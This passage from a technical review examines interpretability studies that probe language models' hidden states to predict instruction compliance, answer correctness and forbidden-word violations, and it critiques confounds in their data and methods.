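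They also removed information from the hidden states. For a requirement B, they trained a linear probe, projected its direction out of the states, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell below 55%. They then removed all the directions found for B from the states for another requirement, A, and tested A's probe again. The measure of damage is:

NormDrop = (Acc_base − Acc_ablated) / (Acc_base − 0.5)

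For example, if the accuracy of A's probe falls from 90% to 70%, NormDrop is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing. A fall from 60% to 55% also gives 0.5, so the measure exaggerates small changes in weak probes.

Removing one probe's directions did little damage to most other probes, and the effects were often not mutual. In Llama, the topic probe depended on directions for sentiment and for leaving out a word. Removing the general probe's directions had little effect on most specialist probes, which is evidence against them all relying on a common signal.

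Rocchetti and Ferrara describe these dependencies as causal, but they measured the effect only on probes, not on the model's output. Some one-way effects could also arise because the procedure removed more directions for some requirements than for others. A comparison with removing the same number of random directions would help test this. The best probes for different requirements often came from different layers, and the researchers acknowledge that comparing directions across layers may add noise. Removing a direction found in layer 5 from a state in layer 25 might do nothing even if both layers contain the same information. The sparse pattern may therefore understate how much the requirements share.

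Finally, they checked whether the directions respond specifically to instructions. They measured the length of each hidden state's projection onto a requirement's directions, and compared prompts containing a requirement with open-ended text such as "What a beautiful". In Llama, open-ended text usually gave low values, except along the directions for topic and toxicity. In Qwen, it often gave higher values than the prompts with requirements, which suggests that the directions capture general features of language. Gemma's results were in between. However, the open-ended text also lacked the formatting that marks user and assistant turns in a chat, so Llama's low values could be due to the missing formatting rather than the missing requirement.

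### Compliance or just the text?

Probes for the four requirements about form reached over 90% accuracy within the first few layers. A model is unlikely to have computed that early whether an answer obeys its prompt, so the probes may be picking up features of the answer's text. In Rocchetti and Ferrara's JSON example, the failed answer has no curly brackets, so a probe could detect the failure without any information about the prompt.

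Reusing answers helps prevent this for word and character counts. The same 20-word sentence can be a success after one prompt and a failure after another, so its length alone does not determine the label. To do well, a probe needs information about whether the length matches the number in the prompt. That information might still come from a simple comparison unrelated to whatever makes the model write the right number of words.

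The results for the two requirements about single words are more suspicious. Both requirements depend on whether a given word appears in the answer, so their probes should perform about equally well. But the probes for leaving out a word had average accuracies of 0.82 or 0.83, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for including one, and they reached high accuracy in earlier layers.

One possible explanation is that a probe could predict failure from a forbidden word in the answer, without using the prompt. An answer to a prompt that forbids "smoker" fails only if it contains "smoker", and successful answers to prompts that forbid other words will rarely contain it, so the word's presence suggests failure. This shortcut does not work when prompts require a word, because the same sentence about a smoker can satisfy one prompt and fail another. Testing the probes on the same answers without the prompts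 would show how much they rely on such cues.

### How models represent the instruction itself

If Heo and colleagues' probes mostly recognise the instruction type, that information must be easy to extract from the hidden state. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that it is, at least for simple instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym". They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the instruction, before the model had processed the query (in this example, the adjective). They call these states *instruction vectors*.

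The researchers collected 200 rephrasings of each of four instructions. A linear probe identified which instruction an internal state came from with over 98% accuracy, even in models with no instruction training. Rewording an instruction therefore doesn't necessarily hide its type, and a compliance probe could easily learn to use that type. Wording could still affect compliance, because a probe can correctly identify the instruction from two states that lead to different answers.

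Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these states. They copied the states into a run in which a filler token had replaced the instruction, and the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens. Copying states from two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A linear probe can thus identify the instruction even though the model combines the information nonlinearly. In the 1-billion-parameter models, different instructions mostly activated similar attention heads in the earliest layers and different ones later. If compliance works similarly, the models might process different instructions similarly at first without having one direction that predicts whether they will follow them.

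*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that wording changes the strength of a representation. The researchers compared prompts that describe a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that only give examples. Most of their reported results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into words from the model's vocabulary, describes the task, and called these *lexical task heads*. One head produced words such as "cities" for the capitals task and "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

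Across 17 simple tasks, the two styles of prompt shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads. Similar tasks also shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. This is more overlap than Rocchetti and Ferrara found, but most of it is between different ways of requesting the same task. Both results are compatible with a model that has a stable representation of each kind of request but no general representation of compliance.

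The heads were also more active when the model answered correctly. In one failure, the model had to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, a Dodge, but instead named the film the car appears in, *The Blues Brothers*. Yang and colleagues attribute errors like this to a task signal too weak to overcome other associations. To test this, they reran prompts the model had answered wrongly, replacing the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers.

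This suggests that compliance probes might instead measure how strongly the model represents one particular instruction. Such a probe could rank answers within an instruction type it was trained on, respond to changes in wording, and still fail on new types. But Yang and colleagues' main experiments use tasks with one short correct answer. A model can name the right capital in a single step, but to keep a forbidden word out of an essay, it must comply at every token.

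## Whether the signal exists before the first word of output

Heo and colleagues could rank answers by compliance from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and they suggested that the outcome is largely settled before the model writes anything. Rocchetti and Ferrara reached the opposite conclusion after testing Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Before the answer began, their best linear probes were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy then rose sharply, stayed between 0.85 and 0.95 during the answer, and peaked at the token that marks its end. They conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write rather than planning it beforehand, and that the peak may be a final check.

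The low scores that Rocchetti and Ferrara found before the answer follow from the way they built their data. They would have found the same scores in a model that planned every word, so the scores don't support their conclusion. If that conclusion is right, nobody can use hidden states to warn of a failure before the model starts writing.

### One prompt with two answers

A chat format inserts a few markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Rocchetti and Ferrara call these "connectors", and the hidden state at the last one is the prompt-final state.

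One of their example prompts asks for a sentence with four words. They list "The sky is blue." as a success and "I love music." as a failure. The model processes the prompt together with each sentence, which gives two examples for the probe:

| Supplied answer | Label | State at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue. | 1 | h |
| I love music. | 0 | h |

The vector h is identical in both rows because it is computed before the answer. The probe makes the same prediction for both and gets one right, so its accuracy is 50%. A nonlinear probe would do no better, because its input would also be the same in both rows. More generally, if a fraction s of the answers supplied with a prompt comply, no probe that sees only the prompt can have an accuracy above the larger of s and 1 − s. Rocchetti and Ferrara aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures, so s should be close to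 0.5.

Each prompt must have appeared with many answers, because there were few prompts. The researchers wrote five templates per requirement and combined them with a list of options. Sentiment, for example, has only two options, positive and negative, so there are ten distinct prompts for it.

Two of the four models that supplied texts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2b, are identical or closely related to models in the study, so some of the successes may be sentences that the probed model would have written. But the failures were correct answers taken from other versions of the request, not the model's own mistakes. Even if the model was already set to produce a perfect four-word sentence by the end of the prompt, the label would be 0 whenever the researchers attached the three-word sentence "I love music."

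Heo and colleagues labelled answers the models wrote themselves, so the models' states at the end of the prompt could in principle predict the labels. In Rocchetti and Ferrara's data, nothing at the end of the prompt could predict which text comes next, so their result is not evidence against planning.

### What the accuracy during the answer measures

The high accuracy during the answer shows that as the model processes a text somebody else chose, its hidden states come to reflect whether the text fits the request. This would amount to monitoring if it also happened while the model wrote its own answer, and if the model used the information to decide what to write next. Rocchetti and Ferrara tested neither condition. Accuracy could peak at the end even without a final check, because the number of words and the absence of a forbidden word are certain only once the model has processed the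 whole text.

The two studies' results also differ for the middle of the answer, where Heo and colleagues' probes were close to chance. Part of the reason may be that Rocchetti and Ferrara's failures are easier to spot. A negative review paired with a request for a positive one is wrong from the first sentence, whereas a model's own failed résumé may look like a successful one until a keyword fails to appear. Heo and colleagues also tested their probes on new tasks, while Rocchetti and Ferrara, who had only ten sentiment prompts, almost certainly tested their sentiment probes on prompts from the training set.

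A fairer test of timing would have the model write its own answers, balance successes and failures within each instruction type, and train separate probes at the end of the prompt and at several points in the answer. Heo and colleagues used the model's own answers and trained separate probes at those points, but their data were unbalanced, and recognising the instruction type could explain their scores at the end of the prompt. The evidence on compliance therefore doesn't settle whether the signal exists before the first word of output.

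Even a clean positive result would not establish planning, because the model's internal state might reflect only that the request is hard. Planning would require the state to contain information about the coming answer that the model then uses to write it.

### Predicting correct answers before they begin

Researchers have more evidence on a related outcome, whether the model will answer a question correctly. Correctness differs from compliance and often depends on whether the model has learned a fact, which is determined before it receives the question. But studies of correctness use the models' own answers, so they can show whether states at the end of a prompt ever predict success.

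Before a model writes its first word, its hidden states can predict whether it will solve a maths problem. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* read these states at the same kind of markers as Rocchetti and Ferrara's connectors. With greedy decoding, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for a classifier that used only the words of the problem. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe scored 0.68, lower than the 0.73 from counting the words in the prompt.

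How much the hidden state adds to the text of the question is the main uncertainty in this work. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied it in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the states for questions the model answered correctly, averaged those for the rest, and took the difference as their direction:

w = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

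score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. On trivia questions held out of training, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83. But a classifier trained on embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model beat the direction in five of the six models, so prediction may not require access to the hidden states for familiar kinds of question.

The hidden states were more useful on new kinds of question. Without further training, the trivia direction predicted whether a model could name the country a city is in with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the text classifier. This is better evidence that the states contain something about the model's own knowledge, though it may just be how familiar the subject is. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest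 scores. When models replied "I don't know", which counted as a failure, the scores were usually the lowest.

On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the same direction scored only 0.50 to 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently. However, the direction reached 0.78 to 0.86 on single sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the low GSM8K scores are more likely due to the multiple steps in word problems than to arithmetic itself. Directions trained on GSM8K predicted success on it reasonably well. Compliance probes similarly work on the instruction types they were trained on and fail on new ones.

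### How the forecast changes during the answer

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested how well a model's internal representations predict whether its answer will be correct, from the end of the prompt to the end of the answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve maths problems step by step, with greedy decoding. For each model and each of three sets of problems, they trained a small nonlinear network on 10,000 of the model's own answers and tested it on 1,000, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the text alone. The table gives accuracy in percent; guessing would score 50.

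| Model and problems | BERT, before the answer | Probe, before the answer | Probe, halfway | Probe, complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama, school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
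| Mistral, school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 71.4 |

Before the answer began, the probe beat BERT in all six cases, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, the smallest of these gaps could be chance. In most cases, the forecast was nearly as accurate before the first word as halfway through the answer. This pattern is the opposite of Rocchetti and Ferrara's curve, and it was measured on answers the models wrote themselves.

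Some features of the design may make the early forecast look better than it is. Afzal and colleagues chose the layer that worked best before the answer and then used it at every later point. They also cut answers off at 512 tokens, and Llama's olympiad answers averaged about 400. Some failures may therefore be solutions that were cut off before they were finished, and a probe could predict those by detecting problems that need a long solution.

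The late jump for Mistral on algebra, from 67.4% with nine-tenths of the answer written to 80.2% at the end, also has an ordinary explanation. When Mistral got a problem wrong, it often finished by saying that the question or the listed options must contain a mistake. BERT improved at the end too, because this clue is in the text itself.

A probe may predict success before the model has worked out its answer. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama partway through its solutions to 100 problems from each set and told it to answer immediately. When 30% of an olympiad solution was written, the probe could predict success with 73.8% accuracy, but the interrupted answer matched the eventual one only 21% of the time. Interruption is a crude test, because the answers matched only 57% of the time even when 99% of the solution was written. Still, the results are consistent with the early signal reflecting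 the problem's difficulty more than any plan for solving it.

### How far away the answer is

In a multiple-choice test, the first token of the reply can be the answer. Predicting the answer from the prompt-final state then only requires predicting the next token, which is much easier than predicting whether an essay will end with the required sentence. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared base versions of Qwen and Llama models, trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, trained to respond to requests. They trained linear probes on the last layer to predict errors on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

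Before the models wrote any output, the AUROC was 0.61 to 0.87 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.50 to 0.63 for the Llama base models. The instruction-tuned version had a higher AUROC at all four sizes compared, by 0.08 on average. Letting the model write one token raised the AUROC by 0.030 for base models and by only 0.005 for instruction-tuned ones. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves information about correctness earlier.

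But the base models often wrote filler before they answered, so their answers came later. Yeom and colleagues argue that formatting cannot fully explain the gap because the gap appeared in nearly every layer. Their argument is not conclusive, since a model about to write filler may not yet have computed its answer in any layer.

They also examined 500 full-sentence answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B. At each token, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the correct answer. This total distinguished right answers from wrong ones at the point where the model gave its answer, but did no better than chance two or more tokens earlier. This result doesn't rule out an early signal, because the total measures only whether the correct answer is likely to come next. It would be near zero earlier in the sentence even if the hidden state already contained the answer.

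### Longer reasoning

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which leaves more room for the outcome to change after the prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tested this by running GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings and using probes to predict whether a majority vote over five answers to a maths problem would be right.

| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Linear probe, AUROC | Nonlinear probe, AUROC |
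|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe got worse as the model reasoned more and solved more problems. The paper interprets the nonlinear score of 0.76 to mean that, at the high setting, the information is still in the prompt-final state but no longer lies along a single direction.

The evidence for that recovery is weak. The scores are averages over three sets of problems, one of which, the AIME 2025 competition, has only 30. At the high setting the model solved 93.3% of these, leaving only two failures for calculating the AUROC. The recovery also did not appear in the paper's other tests. On programming problems, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one at every setting, and the linear probe showed no steady decline (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69).

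A third test used problems from American school mathematics competitions, for which the researchers also knew how difficult students had found each one. They measured Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The linear probe's correlation with the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one, and the nonlinear probe's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. The linear probe's correlation with difficulty for students hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.83. The state therefore still contained plenty of information about the problem, but the link between the problem and the outcome weakened because, with enough reasoning, the model could solve many problems that students found hard.

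Compliance may behave similarly. A model that drafts a reply, counts the words and revises it can follow an instruction it would otherwise have failed to follow, and the state at the end of the prompt might not predict whether the revision will work. Another natural place to probe such models is after the reasoning and before the visible answer. The paper did not test this position, since all its probes used states from before the reasoning began.

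### Random sampling

When a model picks tokens partly at random, each prompt has some probability of producing an answer that follows the instruction. Researchers can estimate it by generating several answers and calculating the share that comply. If seven out of ten résumés include all the keywords, the estimate is 0.7. A probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt gives all ten résumés the same prediction, which can at best be 0.7. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this limit by removing the randomness.

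Even a perfect estimate of p can have a mediocre AUROC. Suppose a model complies with one prompt 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, and it answers each ten times. That gives 12 successes and 8 failures, which form 96 success-failure pairs. A probe that outputs exactly 0.8 and 0.4 ranks 48 pairs correctly, ties on 40 and ranks 8 incorrectly, for an AUROC of about 0.71, the highest any prompt-final probe could reach on these answers.

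The same reasoning shows how the two studies of compliance differ. Let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Its variance across all answers has two parts:

Var(y) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

Whether a model follows an instruction varies partly between prompts and partly between answers to the same prompt. A probe on the prompt's final token may be able to predict the first part of this variation but cannot predict the second. Heo and colleagues used greedy decoding, so p, the probability that the model follows the instruction on a given prompt, was always 0 or 1 and the second part was zero. Rocchetti and Ferrara used about as many failures as successes for each prompt, which set p near 0.5 throughout and made the first part close to zero. A chat product that samples its tokens falls between these cases, and how well a probe can predict its success depends on how much p varies between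 prompts.

Estimating p accurately takes many answers per problem. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used 50 for the small models but only 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. With five answers and a true p of 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.22. This noise lowers the correlation that any probe can achieve, especially when most problems have similar success rates. Label noise could therefore explain some of the decline at higher reasoning settings, where most of the problems had become easy for the model.

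Sampling also gives later probes an advantage unrelated to monitoring. By the middle of an answer, the model has already sampled half the tokens and may have used a forbidden word. Researchers could trace this effect by probing at several points in the answer and comparing only answers sampled from the same prompt. The AUROC would start at 0.5, and where it began to rise would show when the outcome becomes readable in answers the model wrote itself.

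## Predicting when a forbidden word will appear

The question of timing is simpler when the whole answer is one word. The model's internal state at the end of the prompt then gives a probability for every possible answer, and only random sampling remains. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) used this setting to study the instruction "do not use the word X" in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana, the sole author, posted the preprint in January 2026 and dropped some of its original conclusions in a later revision.

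### Semantic pressure

One of Rana's prompts is "The official currency of Brazil is ___", and the forbidden word is "Real". Another asks for the missing word in "By the ___" and forbids "book". Some of these words are much harder to avoid than others, because the model would almost certainly have written them if nobody had objected. Rana calls this probability *semantic pressure*:

P₀ = probability that the model writes X when the prompt does not forbid it

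"Real", "real" and "Real." are different strings of tokens, so Rana adds up the probabilities of variants that differ in capitalisation, spacing or punctuation. Measuring P₀ requires only extra runs of the model on the prompt without the prohibition, not graded answers or hidden states.

The dataset has 2,500 prompts. Some are idioms with a word missing, some are facts, and some are common-sense statements such as "You use scissors to ___ paper". GPT-5.2 wrote a further group designed to cover the whole range of P₀. Rana added the prohibition to each prompt, sampled 16 answers, and fitted a logistic curve to the resulting 40,000 samples:

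P(violation) = sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

For P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67, and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. For P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.47, and the rate is about 39%. The predicted rate rises from 5% at P₀ = 0 to 45% at P₀ = 1, so under this fit the model obeys the prohibition slightly more often than not even when it would otherwise be certain to write the word. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 2.53 to 3.01. Rana calculated it by resampling whole prompts, which is the right choice because the 16 answers to one prompt are not independent.

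The curve describes average rates well. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples at low pressure and 44% at high pressure, close to the curve's values. The curve is much worse at predicting individual samples, with a pseudo-R² of 0.165, where 0 means no better than predicting the overall average every time.

The January version called the relationship "tight" and put the explained variance at 78%. That figure cannot apply to single answers. If half the answers have a 5% chance of breaking the rule and the other half a 44% chance, the variance of the outcomes is 0.185. The difference between the two halves accounts for 0.038 of that, or about a fifth, which is the most that even a forecaster who knew both rates exactly could explain.

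A weak fit to single samples can still produce a useful ranking. With 100 answers at each end of the range, there would be 5 failures at low pressure and 44 at high pressure, and ranking the answers by pressure alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76. Heo and colleagues' probes score close to this on models of similar size, but all of Rana's prompts have the same instruction type, so recognising the type could not have contributed to the 0.76. The comparison is rough because Rana chose prompts to span the range of pressures. If the model were very likely to use every forbidden word without the instruction, as may happen in practice, P₀ would vary less and be a weaker predictor of failure.

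The data are also sparse at intermediate values of P₀, because 84% of the prompts in the January version had a P₀ below 0.2 or of at least 0.8. The violation rate was 20% or 21% in each of the three bins between those values and 46% in the top bin, which looks more like a jump near the top than a smooth curve.

### How far the prohibition lowers the probability

Let P₁ be the probability of X once the prompt forbids it. Rana defines *suppression* as the difference:

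suppression = P₀ − P₁

Among high-pressure prompts, average suppression was 0.90 when the model complied and 0.19 when it did not. For a prompt with P₀ = 0.95, suppression of 0.90 would reduce the forbidden word's probability to 0.05, while suppression of 0.19 would reduce it only to 0.76. Averaged across the pressure bins, suppression was 0.63 higher when the model complied than when it did not (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65).

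The January version reported that suppression was 4.4 times weaker in failures, but it did not compare prompts of equal pressure. Suppression can't be larger than P₀, so the prohibition can remove almost nothing if the model would hardly ever have written the word anyway. Successes on such prompts lower the average suppression for all successes. Comparing prompts of equal pressure removes this problem.

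Another problem is that suppression and the outcome both depend on P₁. Take two prompts, both with P₀ = 0.95, and suppose that the prohibition lowers the probability of X to 0.05 in one and 0.85 in the other. Sampling 100 answers to each would produce about 5 failures on the first prompt and 85 on the second. Average suppression would then be 0.14 among the failures and 0.79 among the successes. This gap is nearly as large as Rana's, and it arises because a model writes a word more often when the word is more probable. If the model always picked the most probable answer, the link between suppression and the outcome would be even stronger, since the model would fail only when X was more probable than every alternative.

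The gap therefore explains little about why the model fails, but it does show that the prohibition almost eliminates some words and barely affects others, even when the model was equally likely to write them without it. Prompts with the same P₀ differ in some way that P₀ does not capture, so chance is not the only reason for the weak fit to single samples. P₁ would predict the outcome much better. But for a one-word answer, P₁ is the model's output probability, so forecasting from it amounts to reading the answer just before the model gives it. An earlier or independent sign of which prohibitions will work would be more interesting, which is a reason to look inside the network.

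### Reading the layers with the logit lens

A model normally converts a hidden state into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to the state after an earlier layer:

p_layer = softmax(W_U × norm(h_layer))

Here W_U is the model's "unembedding" matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm rescales the state as the model does before its output. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool, includes an example prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At the word "Tower", the top prediction after layer 20 is "France", and "Paris" is third.

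Rana used the lens to track the forbidden word's probability through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B and compared successes with failures. The two groups diverged in the last six layers (22 to 27), where the forbidden word ended up with a high probability in failures, while the prohibition kept it low in successes.

The lens is least reliable in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in two small models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also describes early readings as hard to trust. A low probability for "Real" in an early layer may only mean that the model has not yet put the information into a form that the output matrix can decode.

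### Splitting the score between components

*Direct logit attribution* measures how much each part of the network contributes to the score for a word. Because attention blocks and MLPs all add to the running state, the score for X (its "logit", before the softmax) splits into a sum:

logit(X) = u_X·h_start + Σ u_X·attention_layer + Σ u_X·MLP_layer

The vector u_X is the row of W_U for the forbidden word X, and h_start is the vector that enters the first layer. A positive term raises the score for X, and a negative term lowers it. The formula leaves out the final rescaling, whose scale researchers usually treat as fixed.

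Rana found that in the late layers, the MLPs pushed towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it. In failures, the MLPs pushed harder and attention pushed against it less. The January version showed the opposite for attention. At layer 27, attention pushed against the word more in failures (−0.132) than in successes (−0.048), while the MLP's contribution was +0.386 in failures and +0.097 in successes. Comparing prompts of unequal pressure could have produced the earlier pattern, though the two versions may also differ in which layers they count.

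The circularity of the suppression gap also affects this result. The terms add up to the forbidden word's final score, which is higher in failures, so some of them must be larger. The attribution shows which ones, but it counts only direct contributions. If attention in layer 10 moves information that leads an MLP in layer 25 to write "Real", the method attributes the whole contribution to layer 25.

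### Swapping states between prompts

*Activation patching* is an experiment, whereas the other two methods are observational. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, saves a hidden state from one run, inserts it at the same layer in the other run, and lets the model continue. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a prompt about the location of the Colosseum, which the model would naturally complete with Rome. Replacing one hidden state with its counterpart from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower can change the answer to Paris, which shows that this state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

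Rana's two prompts are the same question with and without the prohibition. If a layer's state carries the effect of the prohibition, inserting that layer's state from the plain run into the prohibited run should raise the forbidden word's probability, and the reverse swap should lower it. Rana reports that swaps in the late layers had both effects, while swaps in layers 0 to 17 had almost none.

Replacing the entire state at the last position in the last layer necessarily replaces the answer, because the model computes its answer from that state. The informative result is how early the swaps begin to work.

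The January version had a different pattern on high-pressure prompts. Inserting states from the plain run lowered the probability of the forbidden word in most layers up to layer 22, by as much as 0.22, and raised it by at most 0.07 in layers 24 to 27. Rana took this as proof that the late layers override the prohibition. But a rise would suggest the opposite, that the replaced states had been reducing the word's probability. The rise is also surprisingly small, since a full swap at the last layer should restore all the probability that the prohibition had removed.

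### Late divergence and early forecasts

A split in the last six layers seems at first to conflict with the results of Heo and colleagues, whose probes did slightly better on layer 14 of 32 than on later layers. If successes and failures look alike until layer 22, a probe on an earlier layer should not be able to predict which will occur.

However, the methods detect different things. A probe might detect how natural the forbidden word would be as an answer, which could predict failure many layers before that information changes the word's score. The logit lens and direct attribution detect only what already points towards the word in the output vocabulary, so they favour late layers. Rana's evidence shows where the outcome becomes visible as a probability, but the information that determines it could be present earlier.

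The lack of an effect from early swaps has a similar explanation. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) patched three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One of their prompts lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the glyph. When they replaced the states at the word "glyph" with those at "fruit" from a matching prompt, the answer often changed to "orange", but only before a certain layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, replacing the state at the last position of the prompt had almost no effect before that layer and some effect after it. Information about an instruction is thus first held at the instruction's own words and reaches the last position later. If Qwen works in the same way, swapping early states at the last position would have no effect even though the model was already processing the prohibition at other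 positions.

There is also direct evidence that a model can encode an instructed answer well before the last layers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would output "True" or "False" under different instructions, including instructions to deceive. At the last position before the answer, probe accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper argues that later layers then adjust the scores so that the instructed word scores highest, which would fit both an early forecast and a late divergence. But predicting which of two words a model will output is easier than predicting whether a prohibition will fail. The direct test would be to train probes on each layer for Rana's prompts, comparing only prompts with similar P₀.

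### The priming sign and its base rate

Telling a model not to say "book" puts the word "book" in the prompt, which could cue the model to say it. The January version used this effect, *priming*, as its main explanation for failures. It counted a failure as priming if the model's attention to the forbidden word exceeded its attention to the negation, or if the prohibition raised the word's probability. In the "By the ___" example, attention was 0.30 to "book" and 0.11 to the negation, and the model answered "book". Of 504 failures, 441 (87.5%) were classified as priming. Rana concluded that naming the forbidden word was the main risk and advised users to avoid naming it.

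The count covered only failures. In the revised version, which also covers successes, the attention sign appears in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Suppose a model fails on 100 prompts and complies on 400, which is about the proportion in the January data. The sign would be present in 90 failures and 372 successes, so 19.5% of the prompts that show it would be failures, compared with 20% of all prompts. The sign is therefore almost useless for predicting failure. The model tends to attend more to a distinctive content word than to "do not", whatever it goes on to write.

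The other half of the old definition is better supported. The prohibition raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In the same 500 prompts, this would be 27 failures and 52 successes, so a prompt where the probability rose would fail about 34% of the time. Some of the difference between failures and successes again follows from the definitions, especially at low pressure. If the model had a 2% chance of writing a word before the prohibition and writes it afterwards, the prohibition has probably made it more likely. The result still allows for genuine priming in a minority of failures. In the other 73% of failures, the prohibition did not raise the word's probability, and Rana now describes most failures as suppression that never takes effect in the final layers.

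The revision also removes most of the support for the advice not to name the forbidden word. Rana had never tested that advice by comparing phrasings. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared prohibitions that named a concept with prohibitions that only described it. Both reduced explicit mentions to zero, versus 48.3% when the prompt asked for the concept. The meaning of the answers still drifted towards the forbidden concept, by a similar amount whether or not the prompt named it.

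Other work gives priming a larger role under some conditions. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) measured the probability of forbidden words in nine models and found that it could rise after an instruction not to mention them. Distracting text on a related subject made this rebound stronger, while repetition helped the models suppress the word. The study traced the rebound to a small set of attention heads in the middle layers, whereas Rana attributes the push towards the word mainly to late MLPs. Both accounts could be right, since the 2025 study used distractors and Rana used a bare question.

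### Longer answers

Unlike most prohibitions, Rana's prompts force a model to choose between following the instruction and answering correctly. The only correct one-word answer to the question about Brazil's currency is "Real", so a model that complies has to be wrong or evasive. Some of the violations at high pressure may occur because the model prioritizes the correct answer over the prohibition, rather than because it loses track of the instruction.

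A model can usually avoid a forbidden word when it gives a longer answer. In the game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using a list of closely related ones. *Don't Say It!* (2026) gave models this task with a limit of 30 words, and also banned any word with the same root as a forbidden one. Gemma-3-4B complied 91.2% of the time. The larger gpt-oss-20b complied 97.4% of the time when it reasoned first and 72.2% when it did not. All three rates are well above Qwen's 56% on Rana's high-pressure prompts, even though Taboo cards forbid the words that come most naturally.

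But the risk that a forbidden word will appear also grows with the length of the answer. If the word had a 0.5% chance of appearing at every step, it would appear at least once in 63% of 200-token answers. This may partly explain why Heo and colleagues' models used forbidden words so often. To measure semantic pressure for long answers, a researcher could sample several without the prohibition and count how many contain the word. Rana measured semantic pressure only for single words, and when a word spans several tokens, the analysis of the layers covers only the first token.

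## Attention to the instruction as a predictor

Studies disagree on whether models pay less attention to an instruction when they break it. In Rana's study of one-word answers, attention to the forbidden word exceeded attention to the negation almost as often in failures as in successes, so this comparison did not predict failure. Two later studies traced attention to the constraint over whole answers. One found less attention in failures, and the other found more. These two studies define failure differently, and they scale attention so differently that the same pattern could lower one score and raise the other.

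### From attention weights to a score

To measure constraint attention, a researcher first has to mark the tokens that state the requirement. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, had GPT-4o pick out these passages and matched them to positions in the prompt. At each step of the answer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads in a layer, then took the mean over the constraint tokens:

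α(layer, t) = (1/|C|) × Σ a_j(layer, t), summed over the tokens j in C

Here C is the set of constraint tokens, and a_j is the average weight on token j at step t. Averaging α over the layers gives the attention per constraint token at each step, which can be plotted over the course of the answer. Multiplying this number by |C| gives the constraint's share of attention.

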